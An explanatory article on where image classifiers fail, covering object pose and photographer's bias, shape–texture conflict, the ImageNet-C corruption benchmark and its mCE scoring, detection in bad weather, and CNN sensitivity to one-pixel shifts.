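# Where vision models fail: object orientation, shape–texture conflict and image corruptions

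## Image classifiers and what counts as a failure

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "strawberry". Since 2012 nearly all of the best classifiers have been neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that a training procedure sets from examples. These networks classify ordinary photographs about as accurately as people do, but many fail when an image changes in ways that hardly trouble a person. Since about 2016 researchers have studied three such changes closely: turning the object, giving it the surface texture of something else, and degrading the image with noise, blur, fog or compression.

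### Training and scoring

Training starts from a large set of photographs, each with a label that people have checked. The network turns the pixels of a photograph into a score for every possible label. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the correct label's score, and repeats this over the whole set many times. Most training procedures also use data augmentation, which means they randomly crop, mirror or otherwise alter the photographs so that the network learns from more varied input.

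A network can do well on its training photographs by memorising them, so researchers test it on photographs held back from training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of these test images for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 error is the share for which the correct label is not among the five highest-scoring labels.

The common reference is ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that nearly everyone uses, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers collected candidate photographs through image search engines and paid crowd workers to confirm that each one showed the class in question. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. The list of classes is odd in places (120 are dog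 breeds), and each image has a single label even if it shows several objects, so a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple. The organisers adopted top-5 scoring so that a network would not be marked wrong for naming the apple first.

The validation and test images came from the same collection procedure as the training images. A high score is therefore evidence that a network can label more photographs of the same kind, but only weak evidence that it can label other kinds.

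Progress on this measure was fast. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists a winning top-5 error of 28.2% in the first ImageNet competition, in 2010, and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification track. The usual figure for human error is 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported 4.94% and claimed the first published result better than a person's, but cautioned that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. The human figure came from an annotator who had practised on the validation images, and human mistakes came mostly from fine distinctions, such as between breeds of terrier, and from not knowing that a class was on the list. On the stricter top-1 measure, *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) gives an accuracy of 80.2% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network used in most experiments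 in this field, and 85.9% for the newer ConvNeXt-Base, which had extra training data.

### Three types of model

A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position of the image and combines their outputs layer by layer. AlexNet, the 60-million-parameter network that won the 2012 competition, is a CNN, and so is ResNet-50. Because the filters are identical everywhere, designers expected a CNN to give an object the same label wherever it appeared in the image. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) traces this expectation to the 1980s and to Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, a forerunner of the CNN, and reports that modern CNNs do not meet it.

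A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and passes information between all of them. Its design builds in much less than a convolutional network's about which parts of an image belong together. It has to learn more of that from data, so developers usually train vision transformers on datasets larger than ImageNet.

Multimodal language models take images and text and answer in words. Usually an image network, often a vision transformer, converts the picture into lists of numbers that the language model processes along with the words of the question. These models have no fixed list of labels, so experimenters either put the permitted answers in the question or match a free answer to a label afterwards, and the score depends partly on how they do this. The training data comes from across the web, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it included a given test image or one much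 like it.

### Distribution shift, and one school bus

Statisticians treat a set of photographs as a sample from a distribution, roughly the range of pictures that a given way of collecting them would produce and how often it would produce each. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses p for the distribution of training images and q for the distribution of corrupted test images. Distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions, whatever its cause, and test images from a shifted distribution are called out-of-distribution. The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images is not sharp. For example, ImageNet's million photographs may well include a few overturned buses, but far too few to affect the score much.

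Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a school bus standing on its wheels. That is the bus's canonical pose, the orientation in which people usually photograph it.

In-plane rotation turns the flat photograph of the bus, for example by a quarter turn, and leaves the same surfaces visible. Any image editor can do this. Out-of-plane rotation turns the bus itself, so that the camera sees different surfaces, such as the roof or the underside. To test it, researchers need new photographs or a three-dimensional model of the bus. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used such models and found that networks which labelled a school bus correctly from the front failed to recognise it when it was flipped over or too close to the camera.

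In a cue-conflict image, shape and texture point to different classes. An example is a picture that keeps the outline of the bus but replaces its yellow paint with leopard fur. Most people would still call it a bus. A network that answers "leopard" has relied on texture, but it is not obvious that this is an error, since the picture contains evidence for both answers. Counting it as a failure requires either taking human judgement as the standard or having a practical reason to care about shape.

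Finally, the original photograph could have random specks scattered over it, as happens in poor light. This is a corruption, a change to image quality that doesn't change the correct label. ImageNet-C, the standard test collection for corruptions, grades the severity of each one from 1 to 5. At severity 1, some are barely noticeable to a person.

### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Each of these changes comes in many versions (angles, textures, patterns of specks), and there are two quite different ways to turn the results into one number.

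Suppose a test uses ten photographs of buses and turns each to five angles, which makes 50 images. Network A mislabels two photographs at every angle and always labels the other eight correctly. Network B mislabels each photograph at exactly one angle, which varies from photograph to photograph. Both networks label 40 of the 50 images correctly, so each has an average accuracy of 80%. Worst-case accuracy counts a photograph as correct only if the network labels it correctly at every angle, so A scores 80% and B scores 0%.

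Let f be the classifier, x an image with correct label y, and T the set of permitted changes to an image. Average accuracy is the probability that f(t(x)) = y for a random image and a random change t from T. Worst-case accuracy is the probability that a random image satisfies f(t(x)) = y for every t in T.

A network's accuracy can be much lower under the worst rotation and shift than under a random one. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images 299 pixels wide by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 24 pixels. A ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of unchanged ImageNet images correctly, and 63.4% after one random rotation and shift. They then tried 775 combinations on each image (31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts) and counted the image as a failure if the network misclassified it under any of them. Accuracy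 fell to 31.4%. With only ten random combinations per image, it was 47.8%. Worst-case accuracy therefore depends on how many combinations are tried, and adding more can only lower it.

Average accuracy also has a weakness, since it depends on what someone chooses to average over. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as expected accuracy over a set of corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the real world. Nobody knows those frequencies well, and the paper's benchmark gives every corruption type equal weight.

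Both measures differ from what most of the literature means by adversarial robustness. In that work, an algorithm computes a separate tiny adjustment for every pixel, tailored to one image and one classifier, until the label changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to adjust, whereas the search by Engstrom and colleagues adjusted only an angle and two shifts. People usually cannot see the pixel adjustments, but they can easily see that a picture has been rotated.

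Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness are mathematically related. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* treats both as properties of the "error set", which contains every image the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness depends on how often a corrupted image lands in that set, and adversarial robustness depends on how far an ordinary image is from its nearest member. But improving one does not necessarily improve the other, as *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) notes. For example, when Engstrom and colleagues applied the worst combination of rotation and shift to handwritten digits, an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 26%, while that of a network trained to resist pixel adjustments fell to 1.2%.

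### Drops need baselines

A network's 60% accuracy on noisy images is hard to interpret without its accuracy on the same images without noise. If it scores 62% on the clean images, the noise did almost no harm and the network was mediocre to begin with. If it scores 85%, the noise lowered its accuracy by 25 points. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich offer a version of their measure that subtracts the error on clean images. But subtraction can make a poor network look very robust, since one with 10% accuracy on clean images can lose at most 10 points. It seems safest to look at accuracy on both clean and noisy images.

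A failure can also be defined as a change in the model's answer, whether or not the answer was right. *Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (Wang, Zhang and Lin, 2025) tested 75 vision models on degraded images and measured consistency (the same answer as on the original image) separately from accuracy (the correct answer). A model that labels a bus as a minibus both before and after noise is added is consistent but inaccurate.

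The other baseline is human accuracy on the changed images. If people can't recognise an object through the noise either, a network's failure shows only that the noise has removed the information needed. *OOWL500* (2021) illustrates both comparisons. It starts from frontal photographs of objects that a network had classified correctly. The network was right on 80 to 90% of other photographs from the same position, which differed only through camera shake, so the effect of pose should be measured from that level rather than from 100%. Accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points between the frontal view and the least favourable pose. People did about as well on this collection as on ImageNet. Their scores are majority votes of three crowd workers, which probably overstates individual accuracy, but it does so for both sets of photographs.

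### Photographer's bias

Pose matters so much to a network trained on more than a million photographs largely because of how people take pictures. They tend to show the subject upright, centred and whole. Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues (2022) remark in *Objaverse* that few people would photograph a television while crouching on the floor behind it. This tendency is called photographer's bias, and image collections taken from the web have it too. ImageNet's organisers tried for variety by telling their workers to accept pictures regardless of clutter or partly hidden objects, but the workers could only choose among photographs that somebody had wanted to take.

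Azulay and Weiss measured the bias by marking the eyes of the dogs in ImageNet's "Tibetan terrier" class, and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. Estimates of how much of the frame the object fills vary with the method. Russakovsky and colleagues give 35.8% for the average class, while Fatima and colleagues give about half. Fatima and colleagues also found that objects rarely appear in the corners. The usual test procedure strengthens the bias, because it shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224 × 224 pixels.

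To test classifiers without this help, Fatima and colleagues cut the object out of each validation image, filled the hole with plausible background, and pasted the object back at a chosen size and position.

| Top-1 accuracy (%) | Original image | Object fills 1/4, centre | Object fills 1/16, centre | Object fills 1/16, corner | Same, on another image's background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 7.0 |
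| ResNet-50, heavier data augmentation | 80.3 | 72.9 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 4.5 |
| ViT-Base | 81.9 | 71.3 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |

Changing the object's size lowers accuracy far more than changing its position, and an unfamiliar background removes most of the accuracy that remains. The transformer follows the same pattern as the CNNs. Heavier augmentation improves accuracy in every column except the last, where accuracy falls slightly. These results call for some caution because an object 56 pixels wide has lost a good deal of detail, and people might do worse on these composites too.

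An ordinary test set cannot expose these failures, because it shares the training set's bias. Even test sets designed to be difficult can be biased. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) found a strong centre bias in ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual poses, and in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier networks got wrong. A network may therefore improve on ObjectNet partly by zooming in on the middle of the picture, without getting better at recognising a chair lying on its back.

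## Blur, noise and weather, 2016–2019

Most ImageNet photographs are sharp, clean and neatly framed. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) ran what they described as the first large-scale test of networks on degraded images. They considered poor image quality a more practical concern than adversarial robustness, because cameras, transmission and storage degrade images all the time, while tailored pixel changes are unlikely to occur by accident.

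### Blur and noise against compression

Dodge and Karam tested four CNNs that others had trained on ImageNet. VGG-CNN-S and a version of AlexNet had the same number of layers, five of them convolutional, but different filters. VGG-16 had 13 convolutional layers. GoogLeNet was deeper still, but had only 7 million parameters, compared with VGG-16's 138 million. Dodge and Karam used ten validation photographs from each of the 1,000 classes and applied one distortion at a time to each photograph.

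| Distortion | Levels tested | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Gaussian filter, standard deviation 1 to 9 pixels | Large losses even at moderate levels |
| Noise | Random amount added to every colour value, standard deviation 10 to 100 | Large losses, slower for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet |
| Contrast | Blend with a grey image, in steps of 10% | Fairly resistant, VGG-16 most of all |
| JPEG compression | Quality setting 2 to 20, out of 100 | Losses only below about 10 |
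| JPEG2000 compression | PSNR of 20 to 40 decibels | Losses only below about 30 |

(PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures how closely the pixels of a degraded picture match the original. Higher is closer.)

In one example, a network correctly labelled a picture of a Persian cat, but labelled it a toy poodle after slight blurring and a chow-chow after light noise was added. With noise of standard deviation 90, average accuracy fell below 20%. Dodge and Karam judged that people could still recognise these pictures easily, but did not test this on people.

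Dodge and Karam also examined the layers of VGG-16 to find where the errors began. Blur hardly changed the first layer's outputs but greatly changed those of the last convolutional layer. Noise clearly changed the first layer's outputs, because many of its filters respond to fine detail and so also respond to noise. Dodge and Karam suggested that blur does so much damage because it removes texture and the networks may depend on particular textures, but they ran no experiment to check this.

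The obvious remedy was to train on degraded images. Dodge and Karam left this to future work, and worried that it might reduce accuracy on high-quality images.

### The same pictures for people and networks

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, supplied the missing human measurements and also tried the remedy.

Participants sat in a dark room with their heads on a chin rest. A picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by 200 milliseconds of patterned noise. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, such as a bear, a bottle or a truck. The brief exposure and the noise were meant to make the comparison with the networks fairer. The networks process a picture in a single pass from first layer to last, whereas the brain also sends signals back from later stages to earlier ones, and the noise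 limits this feedback.

The 16 categories replaced ImageNet's 1,000 because people naturally say "dog" rather than "German shepherd". The experimenters added up a network's probabilities for the ImageNet classes within each category and took the category with the largest total as its answer. They compared the participants with VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

There were twelve experiments, with 82,880 trials in total. Only three to six people took part in each, including one of the authors in most cases, but each person usually gave more than a thousand answers per experiment. The pictures came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already learned from the undistorted versions. If this affected the comparison, it probably favoured the networks.

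Networks and people did about equally well on greyscale pictures and on pictures with every colour switched to its opposite. People did better on the other ten distortions. Their lead was small for three of them:

- lowered contrast
- phase noise, which shifts the wave patterns that make up a picture relative to one another
- power equalisation, which gives all pictures the same mixture of coarse and fine detail.

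It was larger for blur, uniform noise (a random amount added to each pixel), filtering that keeps only fine detail, rotation by quarter turns, and three versions of a distortion that scrambles the picture's local or overall structure.

As the pictures got worse, people still spread their answers over all 16 categories, while each network increasingly favoured a few. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost everything "bottle". Under phase noise it preferred "dog" and "bird". These preferences changed from one distortion to another, and were not fully explained by how common the categories were in the training data.

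### Training on one noise and testing on another

In the second half of the study, Geirhos and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted images, with 16 categories instead of 1,000. A network trained on a single distortion beat the human participants on that distortion, usually by a wide margin. So a standard CNN with standard training can learn to classify very noisy images if the noise is the same in training and testing.

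The advantage of training on one type of noise did not carry over to another, even when the two looked rather alike to a person. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, performed close to chance (6.25% with 16 categories) on uniform noise. A network trained on uniform noise also performed close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise.

Training on more kinds of distortion did not help much either. Two more networks were each trained on every available distortion except one of the two noises. They reached high accuracy on the eight distortions they were trained on, but only 11 to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained only on that noise scored above 70%.

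Nobody measured human accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues assumed from informal viewing that it would be similar to human accuracy on uniform noise. I see little reason to doubt this assumption, since the pictures look so similar.

The paper concludes that training on distorted pictures may not be enough by itself, since the number of possible distortions is unlimited. Earlier work on blur, reviewed by Hendrycks and Dietterich, similarly found that networks adjusted to one type of blur did not cope with other types. But the result for the two noises may not hold in general, because it comes from one architecture and two severe distortions, and some later training methods do help with corruptions that the network has never seen.

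### ImageNet-C

A network that handles one kind of noise may thus fail badly on another, so a test with only one or two distortions can be very misleading. Researchers also chose their own distortions and strengths, which made results hard to compare and let them pick those that gave flattering results. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C as a fixed and varied test to address both problems. It first appeared in their 2018 paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, alongside a collection of icons in different styles. The 2019 version dropped the icons and is the one other researchers use.

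ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, in four families.

| Family | Corruptions, and where they arise |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light); shot noise (the discrete nature of light); impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus; frosted glass; motion (a fast-moving camera); zoom (a camera moving rapidly towards the object) |
| Weather | Snow; frost (ice crystals on the lens); fog; brightness (changing daylight) |
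| Digital | Contrast; elastic transformation (small regions stretched or squeezed); pixelation (a low-resolution picture enlarged); JPEG compression |

Applying 15 corruptions at five severities each produces 75 versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million pictures in total. The program also varies each corruption from picture to picture where possible, so no two photographs get the same fog.

ImageNet-C is supposed to measure how a network copes with corruptions that are new to it, so developers should not train on the 15 test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation) for tuning methods before the final test. The rule against training on the test corruptions has become hard to apply to models trained on web-scale collections, which already contain many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures.

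### Corruption error and its relative version

The 15 corruptions vary in difficulty. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet mislabels 56.5% of pictures with altered brightness and 92.3% of those with impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's errors on the same corruption.

Let E(f, c, s) be the top-1 error of classifier f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

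CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)].

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. AlexNet doesn't need to be a good network, because it only supplies a fixed unit for each corruption.

The relative corruption error subtracts each network's error on clean images, E(f, clean), at every severity before dividing:

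Relative CE(f, c) = [sum over s of (E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean))] / [sum over s of (E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean))].

The mean over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

Here is an example with invented numbers for a single corruption.

| Top-1 error (%), invented | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 395 |
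| Newer model | 24 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 310 |

The newer model's corruption error is 310/395, or 78%. The relative version subtracts five times each model's clean error from its sum. This leaves 310 − 120 = 190 for the newer model and 395 − 215 = 180 for AlexNet, so the newer model's relative corruption error is 190/180, or 106%.

The 78% means that the newer model makes about a fifth fewer errors on the corrupted pictures. The 106% means that corruption adds slightly more to its error than to AlexNet's (38 percentage points on average, against 36). The newer model does better on corrupted pictures because it was already better on clean ones, and its lead shrinks from 19 points to 17. The 78% is more useful for choosing a classifier for a foggy harbour, and the 106% for judging whether a new design has made networks less sensitive to fog.

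### The original scores

The real results for AlexNet and ResNet-50 looked much like the invented ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported these scores for networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
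| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% is measured relative to AlexNet's errors, so it is not an error rate. Multiplying ResNet-50's corruption errors by AlexNet's published error rates shows that ResNet-50 mislabels about 61% of the corrupted pictures on average, compared with about 79% for AlexNet. These error rates are higher than on clean images by about 37 points for ResNet-50 and 35 for AlexNet.

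Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that nearly all of the improvement in mean corruption error came from better accuracy in general. This conclusion depends partly on how robustness is measured. It is correct if robustness means losing few percentage points of accuracy, but less clear if it means keeping a large share of clean accuracy. By that measure, ResNet-50 keeps about 51% of its clean accuracy on corrupted pictures and AlexNet only about 37%.

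It also did not hold for every network in the same study. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 that combines more parallel computations in each layer, has a clean error only one point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 8.5 points lower. The larger ResNeXt-101 did better still. Both ResNeXt networks have relative scores well below 100%, so they improved on AlexNet by both measures.

ResNet-50's relative error varied a lot between corruptions. It was 62% for brightness and 79% for fog, but 132% for JPEG compression and 146% for elastic transformation. A large relative error can come from a small absolute difference. JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error by only 17 points and ResNet-50's by about 23.

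Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a standard noise-removal program to pictures before ResNet-50 classified them, and the mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. The program probably removed fine detail from pictures that had no noise, and this outweighed the gains on noisy ones. A test with noise alone would have made the program look successful, so it was useful to include many other corruptions too. Changes to training worked better, and adding pictures repainted in the style of artworks reduced the mCE to 69.3%.

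Hendrycks and Dietterich also call the networks of the time "decidedly subhuman", but they did not test people on ImageNet-C. The human measurements by Geirhos and colleagues support the general claim for noise and blur but don't provide a human mCE.

### ImageNet-P and flickering labels

ImageNet-C tests whether a model labels corrupted images correctly. ImageNet-P, introduced in the same paper, tests whether the model's label stays the same when an image changes very slightly. Each photograph becomes a short sequence of more than 30 frames. There are ten kinds of sequence, including one in which the picture shifts sideways by one pixel per frame.

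The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs in which the network's top label changes. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and averaging this over the ten kinds of sequence gives the mean flip rate, or mFR. ResNet-50 has an mFR of 58.0%, so its labels change a little over half as often as AlexNet's.

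ResNet-18 still switched labels between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time in sequences that gradually change the picture's size. More accurate models are not always more stable. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better mFR (66.9% against 72.8%).

### Finding objects in bad weather

Many practical systems need an object detector, which draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the 15 corruptions to the detection datasets Pascal VOC and COCO, which contain everyday scenes, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes.

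Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by their average score over all corruptions and severities, and also report this average as a percentage of the score on clean pictures. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector built on ResNet-50, kept 60.4% of its clean performance on Pascal VOC, 50.2% on COCO and 33.4% on Cityscapes. They note that Cityscapes has many small objects, which may explain its lower figure. The Pascal VOC score uses a more lenient rule for how closely a predicted box must fit the object, so the three percentages are not strictly comparable.

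Michaelis and colleagues then replaced the detector's image-processing network with larger and more accurate ones. Each corruption except blur lowered the score by roughly the same number of points, regardless of the detector's clean score. Better detectors therefore kept a larger share of their performance, rising from 50.2% to 56.6% on COCO. In classification, the loss in points had also stayed roughly constant between AlexNet and ResNet-50, which looked like no progress when measured as the difference between clean and corrupted scores. Michaelis and colleagues divided the corrupted score by the clean score instead, and so described a similar pattern as an increase in robustness.

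### Is synthetic fog a good stand-in for fog?

All of ImageNet-C's corruptions are synthetic. A program adds fog by laying a random cloud pattern over the photograph without accounting for depth, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If networks respond to peculiarities of the program, a lower mCE may not mean better performance in real weather.

Michaelis and colleagues offer the period's most direct evidence on whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to real weather. They trained Faster R-CNN on driving scenes recorded in clear daytime conditions and tested it on scenes with real rain, real snow and darkness. Their fog test used another simulation, though a more realistic one. They report that improvements on the synthetic corruptions accompanied improvements on the real ones. This is encouraging, but the real-weather tests used a single detector design,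 so they do not establish that a varied group of classifiers would rank in the same order on ImageNet-C as in real weather.

The choice of corruptions is also debatable. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but no rotations, shifts or partly hidden objects. mCE weights all 15 corruption types equally, so noise and blur make up seven fifteenths of the score. ImageNet-P includes small rotations and shifts, but neither dataset has a category for objects hidden behind others.

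### Severity 3 of what?

A severity level such as "severity 3" selects a setting in a program, not a fixed amount of damage. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much ImageNet-C-style corruptions change a picture. They used photographs from COCO and three measures of difference, including PSNR and LPIPS. LPIPS uses a neural network's internal features to estimate how different two pictures look to a person, and a higher value means a bigger difference.

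Measured by LPIPS, Gaussian noise at severity 2 (0.419) is about as strong as JPEG compression at severity 5 (0.416). The severity scale is also inconsistent within a single corruption. For elastic transformation, LPIPS falls from 0.511 at severity 2 to 0.207 at severity 3, and is 0.404 at severity 5.

Corruptions with the same name can also differ at the same severity level. Becker and colleagues compared the Gaussian blur from the ImageNet-C family with the Gaussian blur in a library for image-quality research. At severity 1, the library's version leaves the image unchanged, while the ImageNet-C version scores 0.171. At severity 3, the library's version scores 0.161 and the ImageNet-C version scores 0.402.

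Setting all corruptions to equal strength is difficult because the measures of strength disagree. Fog at severity 1 does more damage than Gaussian noise at severity 3 by PSNR (13.9 against 15.8 decibels), but much less by LPIPS (0.206 against 0.513). Both results make sense because fog changes the value of nearly every pixel but leaves outlines visible. Wang and colleagues also found with their 75 models that measures designed around human vision predict rather poorly how much a degradation will harm a machine's performance. Becker and colleagues therefore keep the original severities and publish the measured strengths next to them.

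mCE partly corrects for differences in difficulty between corruptions by dividing a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's before averaging. But a corruption's difficulty for AlexNet may not match its difficulty for a person or a newer network. The correction also doesn't apply to graphs that plot accuracy against severity for several corruptions.

### Families and causes

The four families do not consistently group corruptions by physical cause. "Digital" covers contrast, compression, pixelation and elastic stretching, which have little in common physically. "Weather" includes brightness, although a wrong exposure setting can also brighten a picture.

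Becker and colleagues propose to classify each degradation twice, once by cause and once by visible effect. The cause is the stage at which the damage arises:

- the environment
- the lens and sensor
- the processing and compression of the picture
- its transfer through the rest of the system.

The effects include noise, blur, compression marks, colour changes and obstruction. Combining the two gives twelve groups. These keep ImageNet-C's noise and blur families whole, but put each of its four digital corruptions in a different group and move brightness from weather to a group for illumination and exposure.

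A detector that handles one kind of blur may still fail on another because their causes differ. Defocus depends on the aperture and the distance to the object, while motion blur depends on shutter time and movement. Smoothing by the camera's software is often uniform across the picture.

The new grouping doesn't change any mCE score, because mCE averages over all 15 corruptions regardless of family. It does affect claims about families. For example, a network described as "robust to digital corruptions" could do well on average but badly on one of the four. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are still partly a matter of convention, since real damage often has several causes.

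Sorting by cause also makes it easier to see what ImageNet-C leaves out. Becker and colleagues added 16 simulated camera and system faults, including damaged sensors, memory errors and bad data connections, and tested object detectors on them. Some of these faults caused abrupt collapses in performance that the usual corruptions had not revealed.

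## Small shifts and turns of the image, 2017–2019

Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel does not damage it, unlike adding noise or fog. Fukushima claimed that shifting a pattern had no effect on the final layer of his neocognitron, and demonstrated this with characters.

Designers expected the same of CNNs. When an object moves, the filter outputs should move with it, a property called shift-equivariance. Pooling merges neighbouring outputs into one number, and many networks end by averaging over all positions, so the final answer should not change, which is called shift-invariance. Random cropping during training also puts each object in slightly different places. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) still listed translation invariance among the properties that make convolutions suitable for images.

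### One pixel

Azulay and Weiss tested three CNNs from each of two software libraries on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They made a pair of nearly identical pictures from each photograph in four different ways:

- cut out a random square, resize it to the network's input size, then move the square by one pixel diagonally and repeat
- shrink the photograph to about 100 pixels, place it on a black canvas, and move it by one pixel
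- do the same, but fill the canvas with colours that continue the photograph's edges
- leave the small photograph where it is and enlarge it by one pixel.

With the moving square, ResNet-50's top label changed for 6% of the photographs in one library's version of the network and 14% in the other's. On the black canvas, it changed for 20% and 29%, respectively. Each photograph received one fixed change, with no search for harmful shifts. Near-ties between two labels do not fully explain these results, because on the black canvas the probability of the original top label changed by about nine percentage points on average.

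Much of the difference between the methods arises because small photographs on black canvases are unlike the images in ImageNet. When Azulay and Weiss made the embedded photograph nearly as large as the canvas, the rate of changed labels in the newer networks fell from about 30% to about 10%.

### Why pooling is sensitive to position

The architectural explanation is subsampling, or keeping only some of a layer's outputs to save computation. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows the problem with a one-dimensional example, in which max-pooling divides a signal into pairs and keeps the larger value of each pair.

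| | Signal | After max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Shifted by one place | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |

(The value that leaves on the left comes back on the right.)

The pattern has disappeared from the second output. Averaging over all positions does not remove the difference, since the average is 0.5 for the first output and 1 for the second.

Max-pooling combines two steps. The network first takes the larger value of every overlapping pair, which turns the original signal into 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. This step is harmless because shifting the input only shifts the resulting values. The network then keeps every second value, which gives 0 1 0 1 if it starts from the first position and 1 1 1 1 if it starts from the second. Shifting the input by one place switches the output between these two results.

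Engineers call this aliasing. Under the sampling theorem, a signal must be sampled at a rate at least twice its highest frequency to be represented faithfully. Keeping every second value breaks this rule when the values change quickly from one place to the next.

In the example, shifting the input by two places keeps the output pattern the same and moves it one place along, giving 1 0 1 0. But a deep network subsamples repeatedly, and the factors multiply. Azulay and Weiss give a total factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks they tested, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts (60 × 60).

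Measurements inside networks support this account. Zhang found that a CNN's internal outputs shifted exactly with the image up to the first subsampling step, and that they matched the shift less closely after each later one. Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the outputs of different layers. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the labels predicted from early layers, and the rate rose with depth.

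### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's fix, which is standard in signal processing, is to blur the values before discarding any of them. In the intermediate signal 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, the blur replaces each value with a weighted average that gives the value itself a weight of 1/2 and each of its two neighbours a weight of 1/4. Keeping every second value then gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 for the original signal and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 for the shifted one. The two outputs still differ, but by less than without the blur, and both average 0.75.

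Earlier designers treated blurring and max-pooling as alternatives, and mostly chose max-pooling because it gave better accuracy. Zhang put a blur between the two steps of max-pooling and also added one to convolutions that skip positions.

Zhang measured the effect by consistency, which is how often a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted versions of a picture. With a filter five values wide, ResNet-50's consistency on ImageNet rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, and its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.0%. The gain in accuracy was unexpected, since blurring removes information. Doubling the number of layers instead (ResNet-101) raised consistency by only 0.6 points. The blur also helped somewhat with corruptions, lowering the mCE from 76.4% to 73.4%.

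Even so, the repaired ResNet-50 classified the two images differently in almost 9% of the pairs. The results were much better on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels wide, in ten classes. The widest filter raised the consistency of a network trained without shifted pictures from 88.1% to 98.1%. When training included random shifts, consistency was already 96.6% and rose to 98.8%, though accuracy fell by about half a percentage point.

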